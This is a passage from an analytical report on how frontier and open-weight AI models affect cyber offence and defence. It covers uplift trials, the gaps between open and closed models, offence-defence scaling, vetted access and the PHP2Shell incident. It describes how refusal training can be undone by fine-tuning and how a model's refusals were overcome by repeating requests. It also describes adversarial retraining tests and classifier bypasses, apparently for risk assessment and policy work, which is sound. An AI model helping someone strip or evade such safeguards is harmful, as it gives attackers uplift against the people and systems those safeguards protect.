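Anthropic's later threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) concludes that in the cyber cases, Claude made attacks cheaper but did not enable new ones. Lower costs still count as uplift because they let a criminal attempt more attacks. None of the report's cases involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, except one case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.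 That is mildly reassuring about Fable 5's safeguards, but the model was on the market for only part of that period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

### Expert attackers, scale, persistence and later models

Trials mostly recruit novices because novices are plentiful and developers worry about creating new attackers. Experts are scarce and expensive, and those who work for hostile governments won't volunteer. AI may raise an expert's chance of success by fewer percentage points than a novice's, yet the smaller increase may lead to more harm. For example, raising an intelligence service's chance of entering a power company's network from 60% to 65% may endanger the public more than raising a teenager's chance of defacing a website by 18 points.

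Trials also measure success per person or per attempt, while agents can greatly increase the number of attempts. Suppose a criminal can attack five companies a month and succeeds 20% of the time, for an average of one victim. With an agent, they can attack 200 companies a month and succeed 5% of the time, for an average of ten victims. A trial that measured success per attempt would show a drop of 15 percentage points.

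Persistence has a similar effect. A participant who gets stuck after eight hours goes home, but an attacker can return the next day or pay for an agent to continue overnight. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI. Real defenders can notice and stop those attempts, but the tests leave this out too. In July, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The net error is hard to predict, because trials may underestimate a patient attacker with a large budget and overestimate what an agent can do against a company that monitors its network.

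The hardest problem to avoid is that models improve while researchers are still analysing the last trial. Both RAND's human trial and the biology trial took about eight months from the first session to publication. Cyber time horizons would more than triple in that period if they doubled at the rate AISI estimated in February. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

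RAND's follow-up suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep the tasks and the control group's results, run each new model on the same tasks as an agent, and compare. Each run costs a few dollars and takes hours. Researchers still need a human trial to measure what people can do without the model, and the method stops being useful once agents solve every task, as they did with RAND's. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that new tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although these tests would be more expensive to build and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

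## Models whose weights are public

The agents in RAND's follow-up ran on hosted models, which Anthropic could have restricted or withdrawn if the results had alarmed it. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, use the model unobserved and pass it on. Neither standard works well for such models. A strict output test would reject nearly all of them, while a marginal test can approve each new one because the previous one is still available.

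### What a developer gives up

Refusal training works by adjusting a model's weights, so people who have the weights can undo it by adjusting them again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published in November 2026, cites research in which training on a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it. An attacker can get the model to write those examples. Companies that retrain a model on harmless data for their own purposes sometimes weaken its refusals by accident.

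Attackers may not need to go to this trouble. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests, but testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. If a model does keep refusing, one skilled team can remove the refusals and post the altered model for everyone else to use.

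Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable protections, because nobody can reactivate a skill the model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information later, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. The approach is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, because a model that knows little about how software breaks will be bad at repairing it.

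The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Anthropic couldn't have done its study of 832 banned accounts with an open-weight model, because the users would have been working on their own machines or somebody else's servers. A developer that underestimated the danger may therefore never find out. It can look for similar misuse on hosted services and for altered copies that people post publicly, but these are indirect signs.

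Finally, the developer can't recall the model. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5, it changed what every user could do. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and attackers will keep the old version.

A difference in how long access lasts can matter more than a difference in ability. Suppose access to a certain skill leads to an extra 0.01 serious attacks a month. If the access comes from a bypass that the developer closes after three weeks, it causes about 0.007 extra attacks. If it comes from open weights that stay useful to attackers for two years, it causes 0.24, roughly 34 times as many. A tolerance for added risk should therefore cover the whole period in which an open-weight model is useful to attackers, not only a typical month.

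### How this strains each standard

Someone with a model's weights can almost always get it to give a prohibited answer, so a test that rules out any model that can give such answers would exclude even open-weight models that help a hacker less than a good textbook does.

A weak model could fall below a risk ceiling, but the developer has to estimate the total risk once, before release, and cannot undo the release if the estimate is wrong. A company that hosts its model can start cautiously, watch what happens and tighten its safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that thresholds for open-weight models should be lower, because a level of ability tolerable behind a company's safeguards may not be tolerable without them. They also want developers to judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining, rather than by its behaviour at release.

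Under the marginal standard, one careless open release weakens the case against every later model of similar ability, because the release permanently changes the baseline.

### The case for asking what a release adds

The strongest reason to use the marginal standard here is that openness has large benefits, which an output test ignores. It would be a mistake to give up those benefits to keep attackers from getting help they already had. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without sending data to another company. Researchers can examine its internal workings, as AISI's staff do for some of their safety research. Users don't have to worry that the developer will change or retire the model they depend on, and people who speak languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs. Security teams can also run it on their own systems to look for flaws.

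The early evidence against open models was weak, since most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had not clearly assessed how much risk these models added.

The US government took a similar view that July, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA examined the marginal risks and benefits of open weights and concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that, as part of this approach, the NTIA wanted the government to maintain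 a portfolio of risk cases and thresholds.

This was reasonable advice when open models were poor hackers, but it depended on someone doing the monitoring and being able to respond. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since done some monitoring, evaluating several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2.

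The response has developed less. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published their findings four days before the company planned to release the weights. This gave defenders useful warning, but neither agency had authority over the release. The White House's voluntary framework for frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

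In August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become if a capable attacker retrained it (Wallace, Watkins et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The researchers trained the model themselves to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, rather than waiting for someone else to misuse it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges. They called this malicious fine-tuning and compared the results with those of closed and open models.

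The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with OpenAI's threshold is close to an absolute test, and the comparison with other open models is a marginal test. A model can pass one and fail the other, so passing both is better evidence than passing only one.

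The test is still limited evidence. It shows what one team could get from the model with 2025 methods, and a later attacker may have better training techniques or agent software. The developer of a hosted model can repeat its tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the results change, but OpenAI could not add safeguards to copies of gpt-oss that people already had. The threshold comparison also depends on how well OpenAI chose the threshold.

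Even so, testing a model after adversarial retraining is the most sensible approach the sources describe, because attackers won't use the version that still refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI and Z.ai now recommend such tests for every frontier open-weight developer.

### Comparing one open release with the last

The Berkeley researchers advise developers to measure increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". They warn developers who release weights against justifying a new model by saying it is only slightly more dangerous than an earlier release, because the baseline would then rise with each release.

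This warning applies most strongly when a model's weights are public. A company can lower the baseline again by retiring an old hosted model, but only better defences can reduce the danger from an open-weight model.

Open-weight models improved in quick succession in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average in AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, averaged 17 steps and once completed the whole attack. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which led the open-weight models on a cyber index at the time. Moonshot could have described Kimi K3 as six steps better than a model anyone could already download, but the increase would have been much larger against a baseline without modern AI.

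A supporter of the marginal standard can reply that the comparison with the last release is accurate. Once GLM-5.3 is public, blocking a second model of equal ability does little to protect anyone, and the second model may have benefits. This is a good argument for treating the second release differently from the first. But it doesn't justify permitting a third model that is more capable than both, and it doesn't help the first developer decide whether to release.

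An open model that is only as capable as a closed one can still give uplift if it is cheaper to use, and a comparison of ability alone would miss this. AISI looked at tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one, both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a criminal with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with the closed model and nearly 3,600 with the open one. AISI did not buy its own access at the advertised prices, so actual costs may vary.

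### The gap in cyber ability in late 2026

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at hacking, by about half a year on the latest estimate. Evaluators calculate this gap by finding the closed model that an open one roughly matches and counting the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Roughly matches | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
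| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it used only a few networks and a model may stall on them from poor long-term planning instead of poor hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

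The latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks came from the research group Epoch AI in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

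AISI and Epoch AI measured the gap differently, so their figures don't show that it widened between July and October. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counted back from October in its newsletter. GPT-5.4 came out in March and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap is about five months by AISI's method.

An average score can also hide a large difference between models at the most dangerous step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which models develop attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that outcome for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

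Kimi K3 could complete the attack on the simulated company network, but less reliably than the best closed models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. Kimi K3 did so just three months later, but in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no defenders, so completing the attack showed only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems when someone had already given it access.

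Open models are closer to the frontier on general tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across all abilities since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newly released Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Neither figure measures hacking, so a developer who used one to argue that attackers already had equivalent cyber help would overstate the case.

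Closed models are improving as well. AISI reported no open-weight results on its hardest network, which two OpenAI models solved in December. The July and October estimates are therefore a guide to how long open models usually take to catch up, but are of little use in predicting whether they will soon match the newest abilities.

### What the gap means for a bypass of a closed model

A bypass of a closed model adds most when it exposes an ability that open models don't yet have. This advantage is temporary, because open models will probably catch up. As a rough illustration, suppose they catch up 6.5 months after an ability first appears in a closed model, and the developer closes the bypass in three weeks (about 0.7 months).

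| When closed models first had the ability | When open models match it | Protection gained by the repair |
|---|---|---|
| This month | In 6.5 months | 5.8 months |
| Three months ago | In 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| Six months ago | In two weeks | None |
| A year ago | Already | None |

By the marginal standard, a bypass in the top row is urgent and one in the bottom row hardly matters. This fits AISI's description of the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same help without safeguards. A universal bypass of a newly released model would give some attackers that help at once, and defenders would lose most of their head start.

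Bypassing a hosted model's safeguards is still less harmful than publishing the model's weights. The developer can watch for the technique, eventually block it, and ban accounts, and attackers have to work around each of these measures. A government that would tolerate the release of certain weights therefore has little reason to treat a bypass that exposes the same ability in a hosted model as an emergency.

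The half-year figure should not replace a test of the actual task. Kimi K3 never reached the worst outcome in the browser test, and someone who assumed it was a few months behind at everything would have missed that. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic tested the task and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration from Amazon's report. This is more useful evidence than a match by GPT-5.5, because Moonshot publishes weights, while OpenAI can strengthen GPT-5.5's safeguards at any time.

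Attackers who can't afford the hardware for a large open-weight model can rent access from a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Once an open model is good enough, many attackers may find it easier to use because they don't have to keep finding new ways around a classifier.

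If a developer rates a bypass as critical because no open model can do the same work, it should therefore reassess that severity score when the next strong open model appears. A developer that rates a bypass as harmless because of an open model should show that the open model can do the task at a similar price and without an expert's help.

### The months after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3's weights was an early test of predictions about what would happen when powerful hacking models became public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it thought the model was capable enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify the delay.

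Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that little had visibly changed more than a month after the weights came out. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

By the end of the month, a run of critical software flaws had come to light and Lambert (2026) was less comfortable with the word "fine". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. His comparison has two other weaknesses. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may not have been a full test of what a Mythos leak would do. Attackers who had Mythos in April would also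 have faced defenders with five months' less preparation.

Developers of open-source software often publish a security repair in their code some time before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the repair. One reason for concern about open-weight models is an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out flaws this way for six releases of the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for roughly $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to lure victims to a malicious website to use one.

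In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the rise to attack-automation software combined with either cheap, capable open models or hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC grouped these two kinds of access together, so readers can't tell from its statement how much of the rise came from open-weight models.

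The NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. But it reported greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, which is uplift even without new capability. So far the evidence suggests that public weights have made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, without causing the sudden disaster that some people feared.

### Scaling precautions to distance from the frontier

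Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that a developer should take more care the closer its open-weight model comes to the best closed ones. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has three levels:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model level with the frontier needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance.
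- A model well below it needs only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the developer and the open-source community.

The appeal is that small developers avoid the cost of checks designed for the most powerful systems. A model's distance from the frontier is also relevant to risk because it indicates how long defenders using closed models have had to prepare. A model that can find only the flaws Mythos Preview found months earlier is less dangerous if people have since fixed them.

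The closed frontier is the wrong measure of what a release adds for attackers, because closed models have safeguards that open ones effectively lack. An open-weight model could be half a year behind GPT-6 Astra and still be the most capable model that a criminal can use without restrictions. Its release could therefore add a great deal, even though the proposal might place it in the lightest category. "Well below" is also vague enough for a developer to dispute.

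The reference point for marginal uplift also moves. If a closed developer launches a much stronger model tomorrow, an open-weight model due for release next week needs fewer precautions under this standard, although it is just as useful to attackers as before. Suppose open models stay six months behind closed ones while cyber time horizons keep growing nearly sixfold a year, the rate AISI estimated in February. Developers of open models would be taking the same precautions at the end of that year as at the start, although their models could complete much longer cyber tasks.

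The rest of the framework partly makes up for this. It sets fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including in cyber offence. Under it, developers should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line, and periodically review whether successive releases, taken together, call for a different threshold. The framework also ties the acceptable level of danger to how well society can withstand the harm. That is sensible in principle, but weights spread everywhere, so the relevant society would have to include the places with the weakest defences.

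Z.ai would benefit from a marginal-uplift standard, because its models trail the closed frontier and would often qualify for lighter treatment. It was more careful with GLM-5.3 than such treatment would require. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai released a hosted version, and later the weights. This sequence gave defenders some warning and let Z.ai change its mind at any point before it released the weights. It did not reduce what attackers could do once they had them.

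A better version of the proposal would scale precautions to what a release adds, measured by how far the model surpasses the best open-weight model already available. It would also keep the red lines as a fixed limit, so that many small additions could not together cross them. Under this rule, GLM-5.3 would have needed some of the strictest checks in August, because it outscored every earlier open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

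## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders' uplift matters as well as attackers', because cybersecurity skills are dual use. A safeguard that denies these skills to criminals also denies them to hospitals and banks. If a model helps defenders close more security holes than it helps attackers exploit, the risk with access (R1) can be lower than the risk without it (R0), even though every attacker who uses the model becomes more capable. The uplift trials could not have detected this effect, because nobody was defending the systems.

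### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer one measure of it, the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. If a company spends $4 million on security and an attacker can expect to break in for $1 million, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio favours attackers. The balance depends on the kind of attack and on who is involved, and it can shift as spending grows, even if spending grows equally on both sides.

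Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. Each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defenders missed. The expected number of zero-days is therefore:

Zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Here is the formula applied to an invented system with 100 flaws.

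| Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves attackers with fewer that defenders haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because the enemy can go around the shorter wall.

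In the last two rows, attackers end up with nine times as many zero-days if only they have the better tool as if only defenders have it.

The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. The assumption of independence could easily fail with AI. If both sides use similar tools and find the same 50 flaws, attackers have no zero-days, instead of the 25 they would have if the searches were independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might produce such overlap, which would favour defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite possibility, that randomness in AI models' output leads the two sides to different flaws. Anthropic's finding that several models identified the flaws in Amazon's report doesn't settle whether the two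 sides would find the same new flaws, because the flaws in the report were already public or deliberately planted.

The model also assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, attackers can keep using the flaw until someone writes a patch and every user installs it.

### The case for wide access

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's paper, argues that developers can't remove the ability it describes without making their models worse at repairing software. In her account for Luta Security, the researchers' prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and a model has to recognise a flaw to fix it. She adds that the same is true of foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls can't restrict.

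Her argument is most convincing for finding and fixing flaws. It is less convincing for linking several flaws into a complete attack or evading security software, which nobody needs to do to repair a program. Professional penetration testers need these skills, but there are far fewer of them than programmers with bugs to fix.

After Fable 5 came back with its new classifier, Moussouris objected that it was slowing defenders down. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that most of the organisations that need AI's help would never qualify for Mythos, so they would have to use a weaker model whenever the classifier flagged their work. She also writes that the danger comes from the bugs, not the models' abilities, and that hiding bugs from a model doesn't make them disappear. This is true, but a flaw does little damage until an attacker learns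 of it, and a model can help attackers find it sooner.

Many of her colleagues agreed that the June controls were a mistake. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse them. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* put the number at nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers. Security experts also feared that developers would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid the same controls.

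The signatories' experience is good evidence of what defenders would lose but weaker evidence of how much attackers would gain, especially since Moussouris's colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper when they signed.

Moussouris also cites an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. In 2013, the dozens of countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She says the original rules would have required export licences for sharing urgent information about an attack. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rules and won exemptions for defensive work. Her other precedent is from the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services therefore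 shipped with weak encryption, which made data easy to steal.

These precedents are a good reason to worry about hasty, broadly written controls, but not to reject every control, although the account of Wassenaar comes from someone who campaigned to change the controls there. The Wassenaar remedy was to exempt defensive activity, which requires knowing who is doing the work and why. A licensing official can ask applicants for that information, whereas a classifier can only evaluate the request. The history therefore supports checking users' identities at least as much as it supports opening the model to everyone.

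### The case for restriction

Guo and colleagues reviewed research and real incidents for each stage of attack and defence, and predicted that AI would help attackers more in the short term. They found that AI had influenced attack more than defence, with no work specifically on using AI to deploy repairs. They noted that many defensive tools work just as well for attackers.

Failure also hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can try again after a failure and needs only one exploit that works, while a defender has to guard every weak point. An attacker can profit from a tool that fails against 99 companies and succeeds against the hundredth, but a security team can't let such an unreliable tool rewrite the software that runs a power station.

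Defenders are also slow to deploy fixes. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems, which gives attackers plenty of time to work out the flaw from the published fix.

A single flaw rarely gives an intruder a whole network, and each further step gives the defender another chance to notice, so the saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders must fix them all is a little too pessimistic. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that layered defences help, and they expect the balance to shift towards defenders eventually, as AI makes it easier to write and verify fixes. Some of their evidence is out of date. It comes from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, and the best models of the time did poorly on a leading test of vulnerability detection. Newer models are much better at finding and fixing flaws, but organisations such as hospitals may still fail to install the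 updates.

Later work is more mixed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. Under a stricter test requiring defenders to keep their services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to establish that the two sides are equal. The agents also patched their own contest machines, so they didn't have to wait for thousands of customers to install a fix.

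*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that AI can generate a plausible but wrong report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Wide access can therefore waste the time of the people who write the fixes, even when everyone means well. According to the paper, defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and that the answer depends partly on who gets access. It noted that defenders in critical sectors need tools of proven quality, while attackers do not.

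### What happened when defenders went first

Vetted access is meant to help defenders without helping attackers. The best evidence on how well it works is Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, over the six months before and after the April launch.

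Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. The rise was even larger for high-impact flaws. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China ended in May and showed a less certain increase of only about 40%. Much of the change came from the Glasswing firms' own teams, whose published discoveries rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

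The extra discoveries didn't measurably slow repairs. For flaws that an outside body had reported to software companies, Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. But these figures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The two counts don't cover exactly the same flaws, but the gap suggests a large backlog, and an attacker with a similar model could find flaws in it.

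The share of the firms' newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, mostly because the firms disclosed many more flaws rather than because attackers exploited fewer. The number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction.

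The study therefore shows that early access helped defenders find more flaws, without any sign of a surge in attacks on them. It doesn't show that attacks fell, and it can't show what would have happened if attackers had also had Mythos or when users installed the repairs.

Some of the benefit may have reached companies outside the programme. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other vendors outside China. Mosk cautions that part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

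The main weakness of vetted access is that it leaves out many defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how organisations with few resources and old systems face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defences. It adds that a country can be in the same position if another government cuts off its access, as happened in June when the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

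A head start also helps defenders only if they use it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their letter described a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### An invented example in flaw-days

Flaw-days combine the number of flaws attackers know with the speed of repair. One flaw-day is one known flaw staying open for one day. In an invented example, attackers without a certain model know 5 flaws that each stay open for 300 days, which makes 1,500 flaw-days. With the model, they know 60 flaws, so the total falls only if they each stay open for less than 25 days.

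Giving everyone the model therefore makes people safer only if it also helps defenders cut the repair time more than twelvefold, from 300 days to under 25. Suppose they cut it to 20 days.

| | Defenders lack the model (300 days) | Defenders have the model (20 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack the model (5 flaws) | 1,500 | 100 |
| Attackers have the model (60 flaws) | 18,000 | 1,200 |

In this example, giving the model to everyone is slightly better than giving it to nobody, and giving it only to defenders is much better than either. The worst outcome by far is the one Moussouris fears, in which a control stops defenders while attackers use something equivalent.

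But vetted access rarely reaches every defender. If it covers half of the systems, the average repair time is 160 days, and attackers without the model have 800 flaw-days. That is still better than open access. But if attackers get past the safeguards, the total rises to 9,600, eight times what it would be if everyone had had the model from the start. A bypass is therefore most dangerous when many defenders are still waiting for access. If the developer can't fix the bypass quickly, giving more defenders access may do more good than making the classifier stricter.

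The average repair time can also be long even when most systems are repaired quickly. If 90% of systems install a repair in 5 days and the other 10% take 400, the average is 44.5 days. With 60 known flaws, that makes 2,670 flaw-days, well above the original 1,500.

Flaw-days are only a rough guide to harm, because flaws differ in severity and attackers can't use them all. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1% of published flaws within two or three months. Twelve times as many known flaws would probably not lead to twelve times as many attacks.

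### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is a real-world test case for both arguments. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 that went unfixed because nobody seemed able to exploit them. In early August 2026, researchers at Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop PHP2Shell, an attack that could take control of PHP servers without an account on them.

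Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes about ten weeks of secret repair work that changed around 200 files. The secret came out on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began appearing on forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its working exploit. The PHP team released emergency updates on 21 October, and operators around the world took websites offline as a precaution. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that AI also helped defenders test the repairs.

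Supporters of wide access can point out that defenders found the PHP flaws before attackers did. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI made much the same point, crediting frontier AI with the discovery. This gives AI slightly too much credit, since the maintainers had known of the underlying bug for two years (Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). The model helped turn a bug that people had dismissed into a working attack, which made the repair urgent. If every model had refused to help write exploits, the bug might have remained unfixed until an attacker with an open-weight model tried to exploit it.

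A known flaw can still be dangerous if nobody has fixed it and a model is the first to make it exploitable. This complicates the Fable 5 case, where help with finding the flaws in Amazon's report seemed less valuable because many of them were already public.

Supporters of restriction can point out that if attackers had made the same discovery in August, they would have had about 70 days before any official patch existed, nearly three times the 25-day limit in the invented example. Secrecy protected websites during those ten weeks, but it would have protected them much less if many attackers had been running the same search with the same model. The danger continued after publication. The threat feed OffSeq reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly before the patches were public, that some real attacks succeeded, and that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the release.

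The case fits Sandle's view in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* (2026) that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. It also suggests that Mosk's finding that repairs kept pace may not extend to projects with fewer resources. The Glasswing firms include some of the richest companies in the world, while a small team maintains PHP.

Accounts of the damage differ. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". Days later, Ferreira's headline said the exploit was ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Attackers may well have broken into some servers while the rush to patch prevented something much worse. Limited damage wouldn't show that the danger was small, since people shut down their sites and installed the updates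 because they thought it was large.

On balance, the PHP case supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports open access or a ban. Defenders needed both a model that could write an exploit and time to use what they learned before attackers caught up.

### What evidence would show who gained

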